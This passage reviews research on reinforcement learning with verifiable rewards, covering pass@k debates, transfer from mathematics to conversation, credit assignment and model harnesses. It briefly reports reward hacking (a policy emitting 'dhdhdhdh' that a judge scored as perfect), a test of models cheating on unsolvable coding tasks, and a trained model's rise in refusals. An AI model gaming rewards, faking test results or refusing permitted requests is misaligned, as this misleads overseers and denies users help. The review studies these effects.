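In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The comparison favours the guesses, because PPO and GRPO answered each question only once. Taking a vote across several answers from each method raised both to about 79% on Countdown. Part of the gains also came from formatting. In a separate breakdown of the Qwen model's GSM8K results, 19.0 points came from fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 came from correcting wrong answers.

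Gan and Isola conclude that a large pretrained model is surrounded by many versions that are better at particular tasks, so almost any search will find one. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues obtained the same gains without changing any weights. Each of their copies adds a different random number to each token's score and keeps those numbers fixed, so it consistently favors some words. Selection and voting then work as before. This method raised OLMo3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3% on MATH-500, while sampling the ordinary model 50 times and voting reached 77.7%.

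A vote finds the right answer only if the model gives that answer more often than any other. If a model is right 40% of the time and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, a vote over 50 sampled answers will nearly always pick the right one. The voting results therefore show how much unreliable ability a model had before training. They are weaker evidence about long reinforcement learning, since the GRPO baseline was trained for 200 updates with answers limited to 1,024 tokens.

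### Tasks on which a program can check the method

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used two puzzles in which a program can check both the selected items and the final number. One asks for the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time, and the other asks for the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 1,500 instances of each puzzle, rewarding only the final number, and tested it on puzzles of other lengths.

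In scheduling, the trained model found the exact set at least once in 256 attempts on 64% of the puzzles, compared with 14% for the base model. Although the paper is often sceptical of RLVR, this result counts against the view that training only makes existing ability more reliable. On rising sequences, the trained model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and it gave the right length more consistently but seldom the right sequence. It had learned to estimate the length. Simple features of the list, such as how often the numbers go up, explained 74% of the variation in its answers and none of the variation in the base model's.

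After training that rewarded the exact sequence, the most common sequence among 256 attempts was right on 42% of the puzzles, up from about 8%. But training did not reliably teach the textbook method for scheduling, which starts by sorting the activities by finishing time. Models rewarded for the exact set often began with a "sorted" list, but only about 2% of those lists were correctly sorted.

### Tasks that the base model almost never solves

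The best-known argument that training adds new ability comes from ProRL, a 2025 method from Nvidia. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference model used to limit drift. The trained model beat the starting model over a wide range of $k$, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt.

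*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used coding tasks on which the model's success rate was near zero before training. After reinforcement learning, the model could write working simulation programs, adapt them to harder variants and combine two kinds of simulation. It still scored near zero when a task needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a perfectly periodic path.

Pretraining data might contain hidden examples of such tasks. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by pretraining a model on a small artificial language, so that all its pretraining data are known. The model first learned basic rules for rewriting symbols and was then trained with a reward based only on its final answer. After this second stage, it solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training the model to imitate its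 own correct answers helped early on, but the gains then levelled off.

### Combining known skills

A new ability may be a new combination of old skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings of text. A model that can apply $f$ and $g$ separately has to predict the result of applying one after the other. They conclude that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine functions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of the functions and also found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy on combinations of different depths.

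*Select and Improve* (2026) got a different result with chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts was effective if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after training but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together.

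*RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that the difference arises because joining two pieces of a program is largely a matter of structure, whereas joining two mathematical techniques may require a new idea. Park, Kaur and Arora say in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that studies often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. To separate the two, they track success on Countdown by the shape of the expression as well as the number of inputs.

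### What a reward can reinforce

Credit assignment helps explain the pattern in these results. An outcome reward can only reinforce text that the policy has sampled. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight rollouts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If training returns to the problem 20 times, for a total of 160 rollouts, the chance of at least one success is about 15%. If the policy instead solves the problem once in a million attempts, that chance falls to 0.016%, and the policy will almost certainly learn nothing from the problem.

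A rare solution can also disappear, as Problem B in the first example shows. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups contain no correct rollout and add nothing to the update. Updates for other problems change the same weights and may make the solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends preserving variety on borderline problems while letting training sharpen the policy on easy ones.

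When a policy almost never solves long problems, it can still learn the skills they combine from shorter ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the policy gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 0.15%. It solves two-step problems 9% of the time, which is often enough for training to learn from them. If that training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the policy solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but in practice the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

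The calculation assumes that the policy already tries to chain the steps. *Select and Improve* suggests that the samples must include such attempts, which a few two-part examples ensured. More precise credit could help the policy learn from partial successes in failed traces, but it can't reward a step that no trace contains.

### Why the tests disagree

When $k$ is large, a model can score well on pass@$k$ by guessing. In the scheduling puzzles the final number is at most 16, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 256 attempts. The base model's pass@256 was close to 100% on that number, but 14% on the exact set. Guessing matters less in the study by Yue and colleagues, who read the base model's reasoning traces for the hardest GSM8K problems it solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning.

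The starting model also affects the result. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@k at large $k$ when the model had first imitated correct solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from the pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. ProRL started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so its results are not directly comparable with those for models that had only been pretrained.

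Task difficulty may explain much of the remaining disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial tasks to control all three stages of training. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do. Pretraining often covers standard mathematics benchmarks more heavily than that. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the order of training problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

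Evidence from short training runs also suggests that training makes existing ability more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mainly improved formatting, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. But more steps on narrow data can also hurt performance, as in the Omni-MATH run.

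### The dispute in 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that gains and losses can occur in the same run. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. The losses increasingly offset the gains, so an unchanged or falling average is poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new. Restricting updates to problems with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updates on problems with more successes could lower pass@256.

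In November, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It found training leaves the model's internal features largely unchanged, so the model improves mostly on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend what the model solves, but it also makes the model forget easier ones. Pass@k can rise on unfamiliar tasks, where little forgetting occurs, and fall in heavily trained subjects, where forgetting hides the gains. Forgetting can even reduce single-attempt accuracy, as it did for the specialized mathematics models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained on narrow data.

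*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), from the same month, is closer to the original sceptical view. It found that training changed the probabilities of the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. This result is compatible with the model learning new combinations of old skills, which need no new representation of arithmetic.

Evidence from controlled tasks now shows that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve in practice. When small open models are trained on ordinary mathematics, greater reliability still explains most of the measured gain. How much each effect contributes in the largest training runs is unknown, because a fair test would need the base model, the training data and many attempts on problems that neither the base model nor the trained model has seen.

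## Testing whether the skill carries over to open-ended tasks

A model that gets better at mathematics may also get better at giving advice or judging an argument. Researchers use the term "transfer" for improvement on kinds of tasks that a model did not train on. Transfer is hard to measure because reasoning models usually differ in many ways besides the tasks they trained on.

### What a transfer test must hold fixed

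The compared models should start from the same base model, since the same training can affect two base models very differently, as random rewards did with Qwen and Llama. The optimiser, the number of prompts and the number of updates should also match, or a longer run may look like a better kind of training.

A change in answer format can look like transfer. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of mathematics problems but puts its answer in the required box only 80% of the time, so it scores 56%. If training on chemistry questions teaches it to always use the box, its score rises to 70% even though it is no better at mathematics. For open-ended answers, the same judge should grade every model, ideally one unconnected to the training reward.

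In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, coding and instruction following. Most models that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other areas. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so this comparison alone can't show whether the cause was the mathematics or the way the models learned it.

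The team therefore trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other areas too, while imitation of worked solutions often made it worse at general tasks. Imitation also changed the model's internal features and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of text the model already writes, whereas imitation pushes it towards text from another source. The experiment compared training methods, so it does not show how much the results depend on the reward.

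### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Training on mathematics with a checker differs from training on conversation with a preference reward model in both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, changed one at a time. They took 5,000 prompts from each of three collections:

- competition mathematics problems from MATH
- web questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, with reference answers
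- open-ended chat requests, such as help with a school science project or places to stay in Hong Kong

A program graded the mathematics answers, and a small model compared the web answers with the references. In other runs, the preference reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the whole answer without a reference. Chat requests have no reference answers, so chat training always used the reward model.

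Everything else stayed the same. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base using PPO with a value model and lambda set to 1. The policy generated one answer of at most 3,072 tokens per prompt. Each run had 60 rounds of 1,024 answers and took 20 to 27 GPU-hours.

The table gives the results in per cent. HumanEval is a set of programming problems. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the win rate, corrected for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison with an older GPT-4 on harder requests.

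| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, model-based checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
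| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat prompts improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics prompts did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The chat-trained model also scored about twice as high as the mathematics-trained model on AlpacaEval 2, which tests conversation. Training on the mathematics prompts with a checker raised scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by 24 points, even though those prompts contained almost no programming.

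The four runs on mathematics and web questions show that the effects of prompts and reward reinforce each other. Compared with training on mathematics with a checker, switching to the reward model adds 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, switching to web questions adds 5.2, and doing both adds 17.9, about 8 points more than the sum of the separate gains. Answers to a competition problem differ mainly in correctness, so the trained model can learn little else from a reward model there, while answers to broader questions can also differ in how clear their explanations are or how useful their examples are.

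Training on 46 times as many prompts, all with checkable answers, brought no visible benefit in conversation. General-Reasoner, a 2025 model from Ma and colleagues, was trained on 230,000 of these web questions using about 1,500 GPU-hours. It scored 16.1% on AIME, higher than any run in the table, but only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. Its training recipe was different, so this comparison is less strict than the others.

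### Why the transfer is uneven

A checker gives the same reward to a clear correct answer and a confusing one, so training does not favour the clear one. A reward model trained on human preferences can favour the clear answer, and it may also recognise correct reasoning. Yin and colleagues suggest this as one reason the reward model could replace the checker on mathematics problems.

The base model may also have had much of the mathematical ability already, in which case many different rewards could bring it out. After training on only 1,000 chat prompts for a quarter as many rounds, the model scored 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was still 34.8%, and rose to 46.4% with 3,000 prompts and 61.2% with 5,000. The larger sets also got more rounds, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more prompts from that of longer training. The study also has no control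 run with random rewards, which would have helped show how much of the gain in mathematics depended on the reward.

Better formatting explains little of the rise in MATH500 scores, according to the team's error analysis. After chat training, the share of answers with sound reasoning but a badly formatted result fell from 1.8% to 0.8%, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. However, the team counted endless repetition, stray formatting markers and answers that only restated the problem as reasoning errors, so part of the improvement could come from learning to finish an answer properly.

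Higher scores on conversation benchmarks are also not necessarily evidence of transfer. Mathematics training with a checker raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but it also reduced the share of Arena-Hard requests on which the model ran into the 4,096-token limit from 25.6% to 3.2%. A model that learns to stop before the limit will win more comparisons even if its advice is no better.

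A test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to hold a conversation, supports this explanation.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | Mathematics, checker | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 68.4 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 |
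| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 43.6 | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 |

On Llama, mathematics training raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 points and Arena-Hard scores by 1.2, while chat training raised them by 14.3 and 19.9. Mathematics scores also rose much less than on Qwen. This is one small model from a different family, but the result suggests that mathematics training improved conversation so much in the Qwen runs mostly because it taught a raw base model to answer requests at all.

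Imitation did worse on the same budget. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH500 fell to 65.8% after imitating 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, and to 46.2% after imitating 5,000 conversations. Neither version improved by more than a point on AlpacaEval 2. This agrees with the contrast Huan and colleagues found between imitation and reinforcement learning.

### How firm the comparison is

Chat training beat mathematics training on conversation under two different judges, though the size of its lead is much less certain. The main judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, from the same company as the models under test. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, the lead shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. No people judged the answers, and the reward model and both judge models may all give high scores to answers that users would not prefer.

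Chat training also produced longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval 2 against about 440 after training with a checker. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, chat training still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0% to 62.8%. Two smaller reward models gave similar results on Arena-Hard but lower ones, about 54%, on AlpacaEval 2. All three reward models were trained on the same preference data, so they could share biases.

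The gap was still widening late in training. Two-thirds of the way through, chat training was at 45.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and mathematics training at 29.7%. By the end, the chat run had gained another 16 points and the mathematics run almost nothing. A longer run might have widened the gap further or exposed flaws in the reward, such as the overlong answers that a Skywork-Reward-V2 model encouraged in the *QUBRIC* experiments. The short runs and 3,072-token limit in this study may have prevented such answers.

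Small differences in mathematics scores are weak evidence here. Yin and colleagues ran only one configuration twice, a mixture of mathematics and chat, and the two runs differed by 1.5 points on AIME and 4.0 on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The 2.6-point lead of mathematics training over chat training on AIME might therefore be chance. With the 8-billion-parameter model, chat training scored higher, at 15.7% to 13.5%. On GPQA, mathematics training with a checker left the 4-billion-parameter model's score unchanged at 43.4%, and training on web questions with a checker lowered it to 38.9%, although most of those questions were about science and engineering.

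The runs also improved pass@k over the base model on the three AIME exams combined, up to 32 attempts. But on the 2026 exam alone, the base model solved 36.7% of the problems within 32 attempts, compared with 30.0% after mathematics training and 26.7% after chat training. These gaps are only two or three problems, and in earlier studies base models often needed more than 32 attempts to overtake trained ones. The test therefore does not establish that either kind of training added new mathematical ability.

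The study's largest limitation is that it did not test models that reason at length. The typical MATH500 answer had about 500 tokens, while reasoning models write tens of thousands on hard problems. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach may need longer answers to develop, and they might transfer differently. The study also did not test agents that use tools. It provides good evidence that small models giving short answers do not learn what makes a conversation good from a checker alone, but weaker evidence about long chains of thought.

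### Combining the two rewards

Developers can combine different kinds of training. Yin and colleagues also mixed mathematics and chat prompts in equal parts, and trained in two stages.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixture, checker for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
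| Mathematics with checker, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics with checker | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Mixing in chat prompts kept almost all of the mathematics gain and most of the gain in conversation. The two-stage runs had twice as much training, so their higher scores do not prove that training in stages is better. Ending with mathematics lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% after chat training to 52.2%, while ending with web questions left it at 60.4%. Narrow training on checkable tasks can therefore reduce a model's existing conversational skill, at least by this measure.

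### Rewarding good conduct in one subject

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied a different kind of transfer in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They tested whether a model that learns to behave well in some situations also behaves well in others. The researchers defined fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a model write realistic conversations that test these traits across twelve subjects. In one conversation, the user cannot trace a medical study that the model cited earlier, and the grading criteria reward the model for plainly withdrawing the claim and not inventing sources.

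One model then trained on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data, and another trained with the same amount of compute but with 5% of those data replaced by the new conversations. On 53 independently built tests of safety, honesty and health advice, the second model scored higher on 44, and its average across all the tests was 9.1 points higher. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and its declines on three.

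Further runs changed the subject of the new conversations or the reward for them.

| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Result against the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Health only | Good conduct | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health |
| All subjects except health and science | Good conduct | Better across ten health and mental health tests |
| All subjects | General helpfulness | No significant gain on ten representative tests |

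The health-only run is the clearest evidence of transfer. One test measures whether a model cheats on a coding task that it can't complete honestly. After training on health conversations, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The run with a general helpfulness reward used the same conversations as the main run, so the improvement came from the reward and not from the conversations alone. Yin and colleagues similarly found that, in conversation, changing the reward on the same web questions made a large difference.

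These tests measure conduct more than problem-solving, and they can resemble the training more than their subjects suggest. Withdrawing a false medical claim and refusing to fake a test result both depend on honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues think this shared tendency probably explains the transfer. The reward also came from written criteria applied to open-ended conversations, so the study does not show that training with a checker has the same effect.

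The model also became more cautious. It fully or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. For everyday requests, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Refusals do not account for the whole gain, since the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests among requests that both models answered. It did better on 14 of the 16 tests that used real users' requests, but by an average of only 3.6 points, so its advantage may be smaller in ordinary use.

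Replacing 5% of the data did not reduce problem-solving ability. Accuracy on GPQA rose from 71.5% to 76.2%, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, from 23.4% to 30.5%. The study does not explain these gains, and its statistical tests account for variation between test questions but not between training runs.

OpenAI did not publish its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) and repeated the main experiment on open models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps, using 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The model improved on the traits in subjects outside its training and on separate safety tests. It also became harder to push into bad behaviour by telling it to play a harmful character, as in OpenAI's study.

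The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. Better data would restore the effect if the first explanation is right, but would help little on these tests if the second is. Until someone tests which is right, the replication is evidence that this kind of transfer can happen outside OpenAI, but not that it happens reliably.

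### Evidence from frontier models

The strongest models have had far more reinforcement learning than any model in these experiments, but their developers do not publish the full mix of training tasks and rewards. If a frontier model improves at an open-ended task, the improvement could have come from training on checkable tasks, from training on similar open-ended tasks scored by a judge, or from a better base model. A persistent weakness is more informative, because it shows that all of this training has not been enough to fix it.

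The evaluation organisation METR found that models are improving both on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, and on tasks that are hard to score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can complete. For checkable tasks, that time is still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

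Models remain weaker at tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rapid progress in software has not brought equal ability in these tasks, but the results cannot show how much of the slower progress is due to transfer.

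A narrower test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), measures research judgement by asking models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The standard error for 92 pairs is about five points, so even the best model was only about two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. In a rerun in November, two newer models did no better than chance.

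The rerun used too few pairs to prove that newer models have become worse, but it makes a large improvement unlikely, even though models advanced quickly in mathematics and code over the same period. The labels are experts' opinions about which proposal is better, and people match them only about three-quarters of the time. The test therefore measures agreement with expert taste, which may differ from the ability to predict which research will succeed.

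Longer reasoning can also fail to help when a model's difficulty is with visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, contains 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text.

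A chain of thought can correct a miscount in a list because the list is in the text to check. If a model misreads a picture, all its later steps may start from the wrong facts. Suppose a model reads a diagram correctly 70% of the time and then reasons correctly 90% of the time, for a score of 63%. Perfect reasoning would raise the score only to 70%, unless it also led the model to look at the diagram again and correct its mistake. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the figures show where the remaining errors are concentrated but don't measure how often models misread pictures in general.

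## Does more precise credit make the learned skill more general?

Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and rewards in their transfer experiments but not how they assigned credit. More precise credit might also make a skill more general, because step-level credit reinforces what caused the success, whereas a uniform grade reinforces everything that accompanied it, including habits that are useless on other tasks. The opposing argument is that errors in credit average out over enough rollouts, so the range of tasks and rewards limits transfer.

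### Causes of success and what accompanies them

Suppose a policy checks its arithmetic in half of its rollouts. It succeeds 80% of the time when it checks and 40% when it doesn't, so it succeeds 60% of the time overall. It also writes "the answer must be a whole number" after 90% of its checks, and never otherwise. This remark is true of every training problem and has no effect on success on those problems, but it is false for many problems in physics.

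| Choice | Average credit from a uniform grade | Ideal credit |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Writing the remark after a check | +0.2 | 0 |
| Leaving out the remark after a check | +0.2 | 0 |

Apart from complications such as clipping, uniform credit and ideal credit produce the same expected update. A uniform grade does give the remark as much credit as the check, which is the argument for more precise credit. But leaving out the remark earns the same +0.2, so the updates that make the remark more likely and those that make it less likely cancel on average.

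The difference is in the noise. With eight rollouts, the typical random push on the remark is about a third as large as the average push towards checking, compared with about 3% with 800 rollouts. A long trace contains thousands of choices like the remark that don't affect success on the training problems, so later rewards don't correct the drift in them. These choices may still matter on other tasks, which is the best reason to expect precise credit to help with transfer when rollouts are limited.

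Even with ideal credit, the remark would become more common, because the policy would still write it after most checks. If training raises the share of rollouts with a check from 50% to 90%, the share with the remark rises from 45% to 81%. Adding physics problems with fractional answers would do more to discourage the remark, because it would lower the success rate on those problems and either kind of credit would penalise it.

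Features that always occur together during training pose a similar problem. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. If an agent always finds its reward beside a red door, step-level credit can show that walking there was useful, but not whether the agent should look for red doors or for rewards.

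### How much a final grade can teach

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known criticism of outcome rewards in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If three of 100 attempts at a problem succeed, training makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who solved the problem would instead review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

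This description is accurate for a single trace but leaves out the partial cancellation between correct and wrong rollouts that Cheng and colleagues observed. Karpathy calls the problem noise, and noise more clearly affects how fast a model learns than how widely the skill applies. He also says that reinforcement learning can find solutions no person would have thought of. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, he writes that training on checkable tasks in several environments led models to break problems down and develop strategies for going back and forth, so coarse credit was evidently enough for models to learn these skills.

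Karpathy doubts that judge models can supply the missing detail. In one training run he describes, the policy began to write "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored as fully correct, so the reward suddenly became perfect. Developers can add such nonsense to the judge's training data, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. He expected training against a judge to work for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, not for 100 or 1,000. Rubric training has since improved answers for more steps than that, although Yang and colleagues found that quality eventually declined.

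Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more optimistic about value models. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he describes a model that follows an idea for 1,000 steps and then concludes that it is unpromising. With a value model, that conclusion could count against the earlier choice of the idea long before the model reaches a final answer. When Patel raised DeepSeek's doubts about learning such values, Sutskever replied that it might be difficult but that deep learning could do it.

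He nevertheless expects value models mainly to save compute, and says developers could achieve the same results without them, but more slowly. He thinks a more fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does well after 100. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks current models resemble the first. Developers may make the problem worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to score well on.

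Sutskever attributes a teenager's ability to sense immediately how well a driving lesson is going, and to correct mistakes without a teacher, to a very robust human value function. Such a function would divide a known reward among steps and also supply a reward where no checker exists. A value model trained on the outcomes of mathematics problems has no comparable basis for judging someone's driving. Making its values more accurate on the training tasks therefore does not necessarily make them reliable on new ones. Sutskever has ideas about how to achieve that reliability but declined to explain them.

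### Tasks that a model can practise repeatedly

Averaging out errors in credit takes many attempts at the same task. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that "grindability" matters as much as verifiability. A task is grindable if many copies of an agent can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that resets exactly. Programming is grindable because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the software. An online purchase is just as easy to check, but a shop will block a thousand agents that try the same checkout.

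Patel offers this as one reason models have improved more slowly at operating computers than at programming. He also mentions the shortage of suitable pretraining data and the space video takes up in the context window, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resets. He expects progress to speed up once models can build faithful copies of common websites and programs.

Building a business or winning an election is harder to simulate. The outcome may take months or years to arrive. The errors in uniform credit can't average out over one attempt, and a developer can't resample from the middle of an election campaign to see whether one decision mattered. If Patel is right, precise credit matters most in such areas, but it would have to come from a model that can already judge unfamiliar work.

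Patel says the leading laboratories are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will produce a general problem-solver. He considers whether this will work an open empirical question. As a reason for doubt, he cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when used with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Because the remark was about context length, it is weak evidence about transfer between subjects.

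His own proposal is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session of real work, the base model would learn to match the predictions of a teacher, which is a copy of the model with the whole session in its context. This needs no checker and gives a signal at every token. Patel points out that once the policy makes a mistake, the rest of its trace follows a path the teacher would never have taken, so the teacher's scores there are of little use. One possible fix is for the teacher to rewrite the trace from the mistake onwards.

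Dense signals don't guarantee a general skill, however. In work that Cui and colleagues cite, self-distillation worsened performance on untrained tasks. Patel also sees an advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning, because its sparse updates change the model only as much as the outcome requires, which protects its other abilities. If Patel is right, the drift in irrelevant choices does less damage than the example of the remark suggests.

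### Generality in the program around the model

In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue that developers need ever more training environments because current networks are poor at compositional generalization, or solving new problems by combining familiar ones. To improve generalization, they propose a better harness, the program outside the network that controls what the model reads at each call and what happens to its output. In their recursive language models, the harness lets the model split a long task into smaller calls to itself and combine the results.

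For example, a model might learn to count complaints in 20 letters by taking a few letters at a time and adding up the counts. The same procedure would work for counting faulty parts in 5,000 inspection reports. The second task is much longer and comes from another field, but each call to the model still involves a short text and a simple question. According to the newsletter writer maeste, a model trained in this way on short tasks generalised to tasks 8 to 32 times longer. If every call is familiar, the model may not need more precise credit to handle the whole task.

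A learned procedure might also transfer to tasks where it is wrong, such as adding up results when the task asks for the largest. Hurley (2026) tested for this in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*. The trained model never used the wrong method of combining results more often than the base model did. One accuracy result seemed to show harm, but the size of the effect changed with the random seed. Hurley also mentions that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the useful transfer with Qwen3-4B.

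The strongest models may depend less on a particular harness. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examines a coding test by the company Ramp, which ran models in their own harnesses and in a generic one. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.4% of the tasks in its own harness and 73.0% in the generic one, while GPT-6 Luna fell from 52.4% to 42.6%. General ability doesn't explain the whole pattern, since GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder, which has almost the same score on an index of overall ability, lost 0.8. The test compares coding tools, so it provides little evidence about the recursive splitting of long tasks.

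Developers can also train the benefit of a harness into the network. *Harness-Zero* (Song, 2026) used an agent guided by a specialised harness to correct a model's responses before they took effect, then trained the model on the corrected traces. Without the specialised harness, the model's average success on knowledge work, tool use and science tasks rose from 23.3% before training to 44.3% after. The original model reached 41.7% with the harness attached. Developers therefore have some choice over whether a skill sits in the program or in the weights.

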